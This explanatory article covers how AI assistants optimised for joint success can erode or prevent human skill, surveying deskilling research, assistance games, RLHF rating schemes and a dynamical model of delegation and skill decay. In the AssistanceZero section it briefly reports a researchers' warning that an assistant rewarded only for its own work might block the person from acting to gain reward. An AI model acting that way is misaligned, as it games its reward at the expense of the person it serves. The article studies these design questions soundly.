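# AI assistants that take over human work and erode skill

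## What it means for an assistant to take over work and weaken skill

AI assistants are programs that carry out part of a person's task on request, such as drafting a letter, proposing a diagnosis or writing software. Their designers mostly try to raise joint success, which is how well the person and the assistant do together on a task, whoever does the work. An assistant can raise joint success by doing more of the work itself, but this gives the person less practice. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that researchers know much less about how design can support people's own performance once the assistant is gone.

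A programmer who maintains a company's billing software might start by asking a coding assistant for single lines and correcting them. After some months, it writes whole functions. Later, it also runs the tests, reads the error messages and fixes its own code, while she reads a summary and approves the change. The software works and releases come out faster. One day the assistant is unavailable and the invoices come out wrong. Her employer cannot tell from a year of successful releases whether she can find the fault.

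### Four changes that look alike

The programmer has delegated work. Delegation means letting the assistant do a task or a share of tasks, and it does not by itself imply any change in ability. An engineer who hands a job to a colleague for a week still knows how to do it. A closely related habit is cognitive offloading, which means handing part of one's thinking to a tool to save effort, as people do with a shopping list. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) takes the idea from a 2016 article by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, who wrote about aids of every kind.

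Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, describe this loss as gradual and partial, with no fixed point at which the skill is gone. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the assistant did the work from the start. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares it to learning to drive with the autopilot always on. A third term, "mis-skilling", often appears alongside these two. Berzin (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, uses it to mean adopting the assistant's errors or biases as one's own.

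Deskilling and never-skilling can each affect both veterans and beginners, because a person's skill varies from task to task. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points out that a senior doctor who meets an unfamiliar presentation is a novice at that presentation. If the system supplies the diagnosis before the doctor has tried to tell the alternatives apart, the doctor may never learn to recognize it. The billing programmer is in the same position whenever she takes up a new programming library.

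Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, doubt that people can learn a skill just by reading what an assistant writes. They argue that people build competence by attempting, failing and revising, and that nobody learns to prove theorems by reading finished proofs. An assistant that does the attempting and revising leaves the learner with only the finished product. They add that collaborative use need not have this effect if the person still does the attempting and revising.

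Checking less carefully is different from losing skill, because an expert can do it with every skill intact. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. Automation bias means following its advice when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. The programmer is complacent if she approves a faulty rounding rule without reading it. She shows automation bias if customers' complaints point to the rule and she still believes the assistant when it says the code is correct. A warning may be enough to make her check carefully again, but she would need practice to regain a lost skill.

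A programmer who uses an AI assistant may let a bug reach customers because she did not look for it or because she could not have found it. One way to tell which is to give her the faulty code without the assistant and tell her it contains an error. If she finds the error, she had the ability but had not been looking. If she fails, closer reading would probably not have helped. The result also depends on effort, since someone who gives up early scores badly whatever she knows, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* lists motivational as well as cognitive capacities among those that sustained AI use may erode.

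### Measuring skill with the assistant removed

Assisted performance, a person's results while the assistant is available, is what employers and schools usually record. Some simple arithmetic shows why it is a poor guide to skill. Let k be the person's skill, k_AI the assistant's skill, and p the share of the work that the person delegates. Suppose, crudely, that the quality of the joint result is an average of the two skills, weighted by who does the work:

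Y = (1 − p)k + p·k_AI

When the assistant's share of the work, p, is 0.9, a ten-point fall in the person's skill, k, lowers the result, Y, by one point. If the assistant improves by two points over the same period, Y still rises by 0.8, which hides the loss. When p is 1, k has no effect on Y. Real work is rarely a plain average, and a person who checks the output well contributes more than her share of the typing suggests. Still, the more she delegates, the less the result reveals about her skill. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist interviewed in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), describes programmers as "borrowing skills from the AI".

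Unaided performance is how well a person does without the assistant, measured immediately or after a delay. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) builds a framework on this measure. It tracks the change in unaided skill, Δk = k₁ − k₀, where k₀ is skill at the start and k₁ is skill after a period of using the assistant. Fan wants the later test to cover both retention over time and transfer to new problems. The framework draws on an old finding in the psychology of learning that conditions that improve performance during practice can weaken lasting learning, and vice versa. Retrieving an answer from memory or correcting one's own mistake makes practice feel harder but often makes the learning last longer. Psychologists call these "desirable difficulties", and an assistant removes them by default.

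A change in one person's score does not isolate the effect of the assistant, because people also improve with practice and tire of tests. Researchers therefore need a group that works without the assistant over the same period, and they compare the two changes:

effect of assistance = Δk (with assistant) − Δk (without)

Suppose both groups start at 60. If the assisted group ends at 66 and the unassisted group at 75, neither has lost skill, but assistance has reduced learning by nine points. If the assisted group ends at 54 while the unassisted group stays at 60, the assisted group has lost skill. A single test at the end would show the assisted group behind in both cases, so it could not distinguish slower learning from lost skill.

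A test on the day the assistant is removed picks up temporary effects, such as the awkwardness of an unfamiliar way of working. Testing again weeks or months later shows whether the gap lasts. Greengrass suggests that later testing could also help distinguish a clinician who has lost a skill from one who never had it. In severe cases, both may fail the same unaided test in the same way. Memory research suggests that forgotten material is quicker to learn a second time, so the clinician who once had the skill should improve faster with renewed exposure. This is still a prediction for skills affected by clinical AI.

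The unaided test must also be comparable to the assisted work. Fan examined records of students who had AI for assignments but not for supervised exams, and concluded that the gap in scores proved little because assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) raises a problem that no unaided test on old tasks would detect. A doctor may keep every skill but find that those skills no longer fit the cases, because medicine has regrouped patients by molecular markers and risk scores.

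### From craft work to AI

Harry Braverman, an American socialist editor who had started out as a coppersmith, did much to popularize the term "deskilling". In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) studied the "scientific management" that the engineer Frederick Taylor promoted around 1900. Taylor wanted managers to gather craft workers' knowledge, keep it in a planning department, and hand back simple written instructions. Braverman described this as separating the conception of work from its execution. It gave managers control over each step and made labour cheaper, because jobs that need little training can go to lower-paid workers.

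Critics objected that Braverman overstated deskilling and neglected "reskilling", as John Bellamy Foster reports in his introduction to the 1998 edition of *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) replies that many readers have reduced Braverman to the claim that work gets steadily simpler, a claim he thought too crude. Braverman conceded that the growth of technical and administrative staff complicates his account, but he held that these new positions mask a long decline for the working class as a whole.

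Braverman's thesis is chiefly about jobs. A machinist whose post goes to a cheaper operator may remain an excellent machinist. Writers on AI sometimes shift from the job to the person. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) first defines deskilling as a reduction in the skill that a task requires, and then as the erosion of a clinician's own reasoning. Either can happen without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Who makes the change also differs. Taylor's managers took the planning away from the workers, while the billing programmer gave hers up gradually because it was convenient.

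Research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, moved attention to the person, typically a pilot or plant operator who supervises an automatic system and must take over when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies" of this situation in 1983. Medical writers have since applied these concerns to AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026) draws on aviation to suggest that trainees should perhaps not use AI tools in clinical care until they reach basic competence. AI safety research came to the subject late. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling.

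### When a lost skill matters

The plainest reason for concern is that assistants fail. When one goes offline or is given a case unlike those it handles well, the person must rely on her own skill. She also needs skill for oversight, which means checking an AI system's output and correcting or stopping it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists human oversight among the safeguards for AI systems in use. Oversight depends on a person who can recognize bad output, and the BMJ article warns that it becomes fragile when junior doctors' own reasoning is underdeveloped.

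People may also want to be able to do things for themselves. In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Ferdman (2025) focuses on human capacities that have value beyond the output they produce, and calls settings where AI makes it harder for people to develop them "capacity-hostile environments". On this view, a student who submits a good essay without learning to reason has lost something, even if the assistant never fails.

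However, technology has long displaced skills that few people miss. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the examples of archers put out of work by gunpowder and scribes replaced by the printing press. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the evidence from previous technologies as a reason to doubt that AI will leave people less capable. Some delegation is also welcome. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (2026) lists documentation, billing and scheduling among the tasks that AI could take over from physicians.

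The calculator is the usual example of harmless offloading. Chalkidis and Søgaard accept it, but only for adults who already know arithmetic. A calculator is also almost never wrong, so its user seldom needs arithmetic to catch an error. Coding assistants, however, make mistakes that take skill to find, and beginners use them. The billing programmer can forget how to format a date without much harm. Forgetting how to trace a fault is more serious, because her approval of the assistant's work is only as reliable as her ability to trace faults in it.

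### What each kind of study can establish

Evidence on these questions comes from very different designs.

| Design | What researchers observe | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey at one point in time | Reported AI use; reported or tested ability | Whether heavier users report or show less ability | No earlier score, and weaker performers may simply use AI more |
| Usage logs | Requests, replies, finished work | How people divide work with the assistant | No unaided performance |
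| Workplace records, before and after | Unaided results on either side of the assistant's arrival | Whether results changed | Cases, staff and workload may change too |
| Experiment with random access | Later unaided performance, with and without prior access | Whether access changed ability in that setting | Participants choose how to use the assistant |
| Experiment with random forms of help | Later unaided performance after answers, hints or feedback | Whether the assistant's design changed ability | Small and specific settings |
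| Formal model | Consequences of stated assumptions | Which assumptions suffice to produce skill loss | The assumptions may be false |

Surveys are the easiest evidence to read too much into. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that a survey at one point in time can associate heavy AI use with weaker critical thinking but cannot establish that anyone's skill declined. Records from before and after an assistant's arrival do show change, but not always its cause. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recounts a dispute over one study of colonoscopies, in which critics objected that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find growths.

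Random assignment deals with that objection if it determines the thing under study. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used three phases of logic puzzles and offered AI only in the middle one, which gave the before and after scores that a good measurement needs. But participants chose whether to ask for help, so those who asked may have differed from the start. Fan finds a subtler form of the same problem in trials that do randomize. An experimenter can assign hints to one group and full answers to another, but cannot control how people think about the help they get. Some people use hints passively, and some check a full answer line by line. Such trials can show that a design works without showing why.

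The designs also cover different people. Fan observes that controlled studies mostly recruit students and novices, up to about a thousand per study, while logs cover millions of conversations, mostly from skilled work. Trials are therefore better at detecting never-skilling than the slow deskilling of experts, which may take longer than experimenters can keep a control group from using the assistant. Workplace records remain valuable for studying experts, despite their faults. Fan found no large-scale study of general-purpose assistants that linked individuals' logs to their own later results on unaided tests.

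Researchers use formal models to derive what a person and an assistant would do under given assumptions about practice, forgetting and reward. Such a model can show whether an assistant rewarded only for working software would ever have reason to leave the billing programmer any of the work, but it cannot show that she has lost her skill.

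## What an assistant trained for joint success is rewarded for

The usual formal model of an assistant is the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, which only the person knows at first. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied an early version. In one test, a person looked for a folder on a computer while the assistant used her clicks to guess which folder she wanted and offered shortcuts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave a more general definition and proposed the game as a way to build AI systems that pursue what people want.

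### The assistance game

At each step of the game the world is in some state, such as the current text of a program. The person and the assistant each choose an action, the state changes, and both receive the same reward:

R(state, human action, assistant action; g)

The letter g stands for the hidden goal, for example what the program should do. The pair's score for the whole task is the expected discounted sum of these rewards over its T steps:

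J = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(T−1)·R_T]

E is the average over possible goals and chance events. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the designer holds the person's policy fixed, the assistant policy with the highest J is called the "best response" to it, and training is a search for that policy.

The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the assistant about her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a person and a robot who make office supplies. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. In one case, she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But if she does that with the robot, it might conclude that she mainly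 wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. The robot has no such reason to teach her to make staples faster, because she makes nothing after her first turn.

### Why the best response puts no value on skill

The reward typically depends on the state of the work, not on who did it. A designer could add reward for a function that the billing programmer wrote herself, since her action is an input to the formula. But if the reward is whether the program passes a set of tests, it is the same whoever wrote the code. In the crude average used earlier, more delegation raises the result whenever the assistant's skill, k_AI, exceeds the person's, k, so the result is then highest when the person delegates everything (p = 1).

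A fixed model of the person leaves out the downside of that choice. Her policy gives the probability of each action in each state, for each goal. These probabilities are the same whether she has written every function in the past year or none of them, so in this model she never learns or forgets. Nothing the assistant does, including taking over her work, can lower k.

Even if the designer corrects this and lets practice change k, the sum J still stops at step T, when the task ends, so it leaves out the skill that the programmer takes to the next task. Under J, her skill has value only if the assistant will need it later in the same task.

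Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that decides how much work to route through an employee who is less skilled than its AI system. If the firm plans for only one period, it routes none through her, because her involvement lowers output and there is no later period in which to use her skill. With two periods, the firm may keep her involved in the first, because the system sometimes fails and she must then do the task alone. The rarer the firm expects failures to be in the second period, the less practice it gives her in the first. How well the system will perform when it works does not affect that choice, because her skill matters only when the system is down. In the second period, the firm routes nothing through her, as in the one-period case.

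A longer horizon helps only if the objective also accounts for what the person can do alone. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a person and an assistant interact many times, and both improve. The paper measures "assistance regret", the gap between the total reward the pair earned and what the best pair of policies would have earned. A pair can have zero assistance regret even if the person only signals what she wants and the assistant does all the work.

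### Building houses with AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to building houses in the video game Minecraft, a much larger problem than earlier researchers had managed. The person sees a blueprint of the house but the assistant does not, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. An action earns +1 if it brings the building one block closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes it one block further away, whether the person or the assistant performs it. The episode ends when the house is finished or after 1,500 steps, and the next one starts with a new house.

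Laidlaw and colleagues' training method extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by searching ahead through possible moves. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next actions, and the assistant uses those predictions to plan. They trained the assistant with simulated people based on 18 recorded building sessions by five volunteers.

One simulated person working alone completed 70.8% of the house on average and took 200 actions, each placing or breaking a block. With the assistant, the pair completed 79.8%, the simulated person took 158 actions, and the assistant built about 27% of the house. This met the standard Laidlaw and colleagues had set in advance, that the pair should complete at least as much of the house with fewer human actions. A second simulated person, which matched the pace of real players more closely, needed 179 actions with the assistant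 instead of 245 alone. Taking fewer actions saves effort, but it also means less practice for someone who wants to get better at building.

Sixteen real players then built a house alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with a weaker assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human helper. They too needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the weaker assistant. Each player built the same house five times, including a practice round, so Laidlaw and colleagues varied the order of the conditions to keep the players' learning from distorting the comparison. A study of skill would have measured that learning as its main result, and tested whether people learned less in rounds when the assistant built the roof.

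The assistant built only a quarter of the house, even though it had no reason to leave work to the person, because it did not know the blueprint. Digging a foundation requires little knowledge of the goal, but adding decorations requires a lot, and a wrong guess loses a point. Uncertainty about g therefore leaves the person some work, but only work that is hard to predict, which may not be what she most needs to practise. As the assistant gets better at guessing, it also leaves her less.

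The shared reward is at least the same whether the person or the assistant does the work. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant only for the blocks it placed correctly itself, to encourage it to build more. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may earn more reward by preventing the person from acting so that it can act instead.

### Fetching the coin, or letting the person fetch it

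*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler case of the same neutrality. A person and an AI agent stand on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can move, and their task is to get a coin. The agent can push the obstacle towards the person, walk through and take the coin, or pull the obstacle back and let the person take the coin. Both options complete the task, so a reward for getting the coin does not distinguish them. If the agent saves a step by taking the coin itself, discounting makes the reward for that option higher.

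Their remedy is to add a reward for what the person achieves. A simple version of this failed in *Honor of Kings*, a team game played five against five. The agent received credit for things that its human partner would have done anyway, learned to follow the partner around the map, and won far fewer games. Gao and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline:

human gain = what the person is expected to achieve after the agent's action − what she would be expected to achieve with the original agent

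They tested the resulting agent with 30 experienced players, whose goals included a high personal score and a larger part in the action. Among the stronger players, the average personal score rose from 8.86 to 10.28, while the share of games won fell from 52% to 46.7%. Among the others, the score rose from 7.44 to 9.1 and wins fell from 34% to 30%. Players still preferred the new agent. The percentages are consistent with about 150 games per group with each agent, which would make the drops eight games and six. Differences that small could easily be chance, although wins also fell slightly in 10,000 simulated games.

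The experiment shows that designers can train an agent to let its partner do more, though joint success may fall somewhat, but not that the partner becomes more skilled. The model of the person stayed fixed during training, and Gao and colleagues measured every score with the agent present. A player who scores well because the agent keeps setting up chances may play no better than before once the agent is gone.

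### Training on people's ratings

Chatbot developers have relied heavily on another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same message, a "reward model" learns to predict which one they prefer, and the assistant learns to write answers that this model scores highly. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the compared conversations differ only in the last message, so in assistance-game terms the horizon is a single answer.

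The instructions for raters can favour finished work. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), on models that handle both images and text, includes a helpfulness scale from 0 to 3. A thorough answer that helps the user "fully understand or solve the issue" gets a 3, and an answer that "may leave the user with more questions" gets a 1. If the billing programmer asked why the invoices were wrong, a good tutor might ask her which step first produced a wrong total, but that reply would score poorly. The scale gives credit for understanding, so raters need not prefer a bare solution to an explained one. But they mark the answer immediately and cannot see whether she finds the next fault by herself. *Position* (2026), which argues for models optimized for users' well-being, notes that ratings from a single session are cheap to collect, while developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and find them hard to turn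 into a training signal.

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) surveys newer methods that train on whole conversations. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing this with an assistance game in which a second language model judges, at the end of the conversation, whether the task is complete. The assistant would then have more reason to ask what the person means and to look for bugs they missed, and less reason to make poor work look good. These would be improvements, but better measurement of the task does not protect the person's skill, because even a perfect judge of the finished task would give full marks to an assistant that had done everything.

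The person's own satisfaction may not protect their skill either. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that was in charge of the work. It broke the task into steps, tracked them, and called on the person for a preference, a judgement or permission, much as it would call a piece of software. Sixteen people planned trips and another 16 outlined stories. Each person worked once this way and once with an ordinary chat assistant that they directed themselves. Travel plans were 86.7% accurate with the AI system in charge and 72.7% accurate with the chat assistant, while stories scored 68.4 and 58.6 respectively. The story writers reported less mental effort with the AI system in charge. The travel planners did too, but the drop could be due to chance. People in both groups found the system easier to use and described it as more of a partner.

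Tang and colleagues conclude that people "did less of the wrong kind of work", which is a serious argument for delegation. Somebody planning one holiday has little reason to become good at checking flight numbers against a budget. For the billing programmer, however, deciding how to break up a problem is a large part of knowing how to trace a fault, so an assistant that does this for her removes the practice she most needs. Each session lasted 15 minutes, with no unaided test afterwards, so the study cannot show whether anyone's planning got worse, though some participants said they felt "carried along". Tang and colleagues defend the design as human-centred because they judge it by usefulness, satisfaction, authorship and perceived quality, but all of these could rise while unaided performance falls.

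### When practice is worth its cost

Some invented numbers show how much unaided work has to matter before an assistant should leave a person tasks for practice. Suppose she succeeds at 80% of tasks alone, so k is 0.80, and the assistant succeeds at 95%. She must do 50 of the next 1,000 tasks unaided, because the assistant is down or the rules forbid using it. If she delegates the other 950, her skill falls to 0.50 by the time she does those 50. If she does 190 of the 950 herself for practice, her skill stays at 0.80.

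| Expected successes | Delegate all 950 | Keep 190 for practice |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's tasks | 950 × 0.95 = 902.5 | 760 × 0.95 = 722 |
| Practice tasks | 0 | 190 × 0.80 = 152 |
| Unaided tasks | 50 × 0.50 = 25 | 50 × 0.80 = 40 |
| Total | 927.5 | 914 |

Practice loses 28.5 successes on the 190 tasks she does less well than the assistant would have, and gains only 15 on the unaided tasks. An assistant that counted every success equally would therefore choose full delegation, even if it forecast her loss of skill exactly and its objective included the unaided tasks. If each unaided success counts w times as much as an ordinary one, practice is the better choice when 15w is more than 28.5, or w is above 1.9. The programmer's employer might well accept that weight for a fault that sends wrong invoices to every customer, but not for formatting a date.

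The threshold depends on the assumptions. If the assistant's success rate rose to 99%, each practice task would reduce joint success by more, and w would have to exceed 2.4. If one round of practice kept her skill at 0.80 through two batches of 50 unaided tasks, the gain would be 30 and practice would be worthwhile with no extra weight. If she also reviewed the assistant's work and caught a share of its errors equal to her final skill (50% without practice and 80% with it), the threshold would drop to about 1.5, because her skill would also improve the results of the delegated tasks.

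### Putting skill into the game

A defender of assistance games can reply that the fault lies in how researchers have filled in the model. The definition allows the state to contain anything that changes and the reward to reflect anything the person cares about. A designer could add skill k to the state, with a rule for how it changes:

next k = f(k, human action, assistant action)

The designer could also include the person's long-run aims in g, so that the reward covers what she can do alone next month. Both additions are necessary. If k is in the state but the reward ends with the task, the assistant could predict the loss of skill but would have no reason to prevent it. If the reward covers skill but the model of the person is fixed, none of the assistant's actions would appear to affect that reward. With both additions, the best response might be to leave her the 190 tasks, or to give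 a hint instead of a solution.

The reply is right about the mathematics, and one kind of human learning has already been included in such a model. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who is still learning what she likes. In each round she requests an option, and a robot chooses either that option or another. She sees how good the chosen option was, but the robot sees only her requests. If the robot assumes that she already knows her preferences and repeats her most frequent request, the pair can get stuck on an inferior option permanently. A robot that takes her learning into account first tries out options for her.

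But success is still measured jointly. Suppose each result is either good or bad, and the person stays with an option after a good result and switches after a bad one. Alone, she would keep making the same proportion of poor choices forever. With the right robot, the pair does as well as the best possible single player, because her requests reveal exactly what she saw. An assistant can therefore achieve the highest joint success with a person who performs badly alone. If skill is to count, a model that includes learning must also reward unaided performance.

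Some designers now propose such rewards. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends a "developmental objective" for systems that divide work between people and AI agents. These systems would track the skills of junior staff and give them tasks at the edge of their ability. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) adds a second goal, improvement in a student's unassisted performance. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) rewards the assistant for a person's influence over events, or empowerment. This is different from rewarding her skill, since she may have that influence only while the assistant is helping.

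The long-run aims are hard to infer. In an assistance game, the assistant learns g from what people do, but a programmer who accepts whole functions may not care about writing them, or may have a deadline. Singh and colleagues cite work by Poulidis and colleagues (2025) in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood its long-term harm. An assistant that took such requests as evidence of what people want would undervalue their skill. It could ask them directly, but to answer, they would have to know which skills they will need later.

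The rule f is a further obstacle. *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans* (2022) describes a teaching problem in which the state is the student's policy and the teacher's actions move it towards an expert's. To solve it, a teacher would need to predict how each exercise changes what the student does. The paper reports that no model of human learning makes this prediction tractable for motor skills, and it focuses instead on teaching a small number of separate skills.

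## Models of how skill and reliance change over time

A simple rule for how practice changes skill can be useful for studying what happens over months or years, even if it is too crude for planning a lesson. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) combines such a rule with another for how much a person delegates. Assistance games usually hold the person's behaviour fixed, but in this model she loses skill by delegating and adjusts how much she delegates based on the results she sees. The assistant has no strategy and does every task she delegates to the same standard.

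### Two equations

The model describes a person who faces a long series of similar tasks. She delegates a share p of them to an AI assistant, does the rest herself and gets feedback on the results. Her skill k and the assistant's skill k_AI are both measured from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the best possible work. The penalty per task is the square of the difference between 1 and the skill level, so it is 0.36 for a person with a skill of 0.4 and 0.04 for an assistant with a skill of 0.8.

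Skill grows with the tasks she does herself and decays with the ones she delegates:

rate of change of k = k(1 − k) × [(1 − p)(1 − k) − Δpk]

Inside the square brackets, (1 − p)(1 − k) is the effect of practice, which is large when she does most of the work and still has much to learn. Δpk is the effect of decay, which is large when she delegates a lot and has much skill to lose. Here Δ is a fixed number, the speed of decay relative to learning, and not a change as in Δk. The factor k(1 − k) keeps skill between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi chose it for mathematical reasons and do not offer it as a finding about human learning.

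Delegation grows whenever the assistant outperforms the person:

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − k)² − (1 − k_AI)²]

The square brackets now contain her penalty minus the assistant's. This difference is positive when the assistant does better work, so she delegates more, and negative when she does better work, so she delegates less. κ sets how quickly her habits change. She never considers how delegating will affect her skill.

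### One stable skill level or two end states

Suppose first that an employer or a school fixes p. Skill then settles at a single level, wherever it started:

stable k = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2, a person who always delegates a fifth of her tasks ends with a skill of 0.67, and one who delegates half ends with 0.33. The loss is limited, and skill recovers if the employer lowers p again.

When p responds to results, the model has two end states instead of that single level. The person ends up either with full skill, delegating nothing, or with no skill, delegating everything. As she delegates more, she practices less and her skill falls, so her own work compares worse with the assistant's and she delegates still more. If she improves fast enough to overtake the assistant, the reverse happens, and she delegates less and gains skill through practice.

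A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each end state. On it lies a balance point, which mathematicians call a saddle, where neither skill nor delegation changes. Her skill there must equal the assistant's, or she would change how much she delegates. Practice must also exactly offset decay, which gives:

k = k_AI and p = (1 − k_AI)/(1 − k_AI + Δk_AI)

With Δ = 2 and k_AI = 0.5, p at the balance point is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. With k_AI = 0.8, it is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11.

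For example, two programmers on opposite sides of the boundary both start with a skill of 0.4 and use an assistant with a skill of 0.5. The first starts by delegating 20% of her tasks and the second 30%. With Δ = 2 and κ = 3, the paper's default values, both improve at first, but both also delegate more because the assistant is still better than they are. The first programmer's skill passes 0.5 after about two units of time, when she is delegating about a quarter of her work. Because she is now better than the assistant, she delegates less and keeps improving. The second programmer's skill rises only to about 0.43. By then she is delegating so much that decay outweighs practice, and her skill starts to fall.

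A skilled person can also end up delegating more. Someone with a skill of 0.7 who hands 90% of her work to the same assistant has reason to cut back, since her own work is better. But she practises so little that her skill drops below 0.5 before her habits have changed much, and after that she gets better results by delegating more.

### Why a better assistant makes matters worse

Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the assistant's skill, k_AI, either lowers the boundary or leaves it unchanged at every level of human skill. A better assistant outperforms more people and by a wider margin, so delegation rises faster and practice disappears sooner. If the assistant's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, both programmers end with no skill. The boundary never falls as human skill rises, so at the programmers' starting skill of 0.4 it is at most 0.11, its level at the balance point. Both programmers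 start with delegation well above that.

The loss also takes longer to show when the assistant is better. A person who starts out less skilled than the assistant at first gets better results by delegating than an identical twin who never uses AI. But the twin keeps practising and, in the model, always approaches full skill. Once the twin overtakes the assistant, the person who delegates is permanently behind. The apparent gain can therefore last no longer than the twin takes to overtake the assistant.

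| Assistant's skill, k_AI | Delegation at the balance point (Δ = 2) | Time for the twin to rise from 0.4 to k_AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10.9 |

The units of time are arbitrary, but the relative durations are meaningful. The temporary benefit lasts about fifteen times as long with an assistant of 0.9 as with one of 0.5. An employer who ran a trial during that period would correctly conclude that work had improved.

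Huang and Vishnoi connect this result to experiments in which people did better with AI and worse afterwards, such as the trials of AI help in teaching. Those experiments tested people after removing the assistant, while the theorem is a stronger claim about how people perform when they still have it. The experiments support the equation for skill more than the prediction that assisted performance will eventually fall behind.

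### What the result depends on

Nobody has fitted the model to data from real people. Huang and Vishnoi describe how to do it and illustrate the method with invented data for one learner over four periods of 50 tasks. The main difficulty is measuring k, because a person who delegates chooses which tasks to keep, and her scores on those tasks may misrepresent her skill. Huang and Vishnoi suggest having people do randomly chosen tasks without AI. It would count against the theory if people on opposite sides of the estimated boundary later had the same unaided skill, or if early reliance made no difference between people who started with equal skill.

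In the general version of the model, skill decays towards a default level, which the main analysis sets at zero for simplicity. A programmer who stopped programming would presumably still remember something. If the default were 0.4, the balance point for an assistant with a skill of 0.8 would rise from 0.11 to 0.2, so people could delegate more before sliding towards the low-skill end state. That state would then be partial skill instead of none. The high-skill end state is just as extreme, because an expert who outperforms the assistant stops using it altogether. Real experts often delegate work they could do better, to save time or effort. Adding that saving to the comparison has the same effect as making the assistant look more skilled, and it enlarges the low-skill region.

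The two end states also appear in simulations with noisy feedback, with two skills instead of one, and with an assistant whose output depends on the user's skill. If the assistant improves over time, the boundary moves, and a person who was on the safe side can end up on the other without changing her habits. These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from a particular choice of formula. But they all assume that delegation weakens skill and that people delegate according to short-run results, so they cannot test those assumptions.

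The model's long-run loss of performance depends most on the assumption that an unaided person eventually surpasses the assistant. In the model, anyone who keeps practising approaches perfect work, while k_AI stays below 1. For many tasks this assumption is already false or soon will be. Suppose practice can take people only to a skill of 0.9 and the assistant is at 0.95. The assistant then always performs better, so delegation rises from any starting point and the high-skill end state disappears. In the long run people get better results than they could have without AI, so there is no loss of joint success, but everyone's unaided skill now decays to the default.

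In that case, only the prediction about skill remains. It still matters if the assistant can fail, someone must check its work, or people value the skill for its own sake.

### Learning from the assistant, and other ways to move the boundary

People may learn something from the work they delegate. In one variant, Huang and Vishnoi let a person who studies the assistant's output move towards its level of skill, with a strength β. The low-skill end state then rises from zero to:

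k = βk_AI/(β + Δ)

With Δ = 2 and k_AI = 0.8, a β of 1 leaves the person with a skill of 0.27. Even if she learned from reading four times as fast as she forgot (β = 8), she would end with 0.64, still below the assistant. Learning this way can never raise her above the assistant's level, and a person who starts above it drifts down towards it. Full delegation is therefore less damaging in this variant, but still dangerous. Modelling a tutor that taught her with exercises and corrections would require a different equation.

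Huang and Vishnoi also consider three interventions, all of which change how people respond to the assistant, not the assistant itself.

A person could react more strongly to evidence against AI than to evidence in its favour. In one example, she cuts back her use of the assistant twice as fast when her own work is better as she increases it when the assistant's is better. This protects people who are already more skilled than the assistant, but it doesn't help a beginner, whose work is never better than the assistant's.

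Alternatively, the person or her institution could attach a penalty to each delegated task to reflect the future value of practice. A penalty of 0.05 per task would make an assistant with a skill of 0.8 as attractive as one with a skill of 0.7, and the balance point would rise from 0.11 to about 0.18. Even if AI beats every expert, a large enough penalty could restore the high-skill end state, though people would then do each task they kept worse than the AI would.

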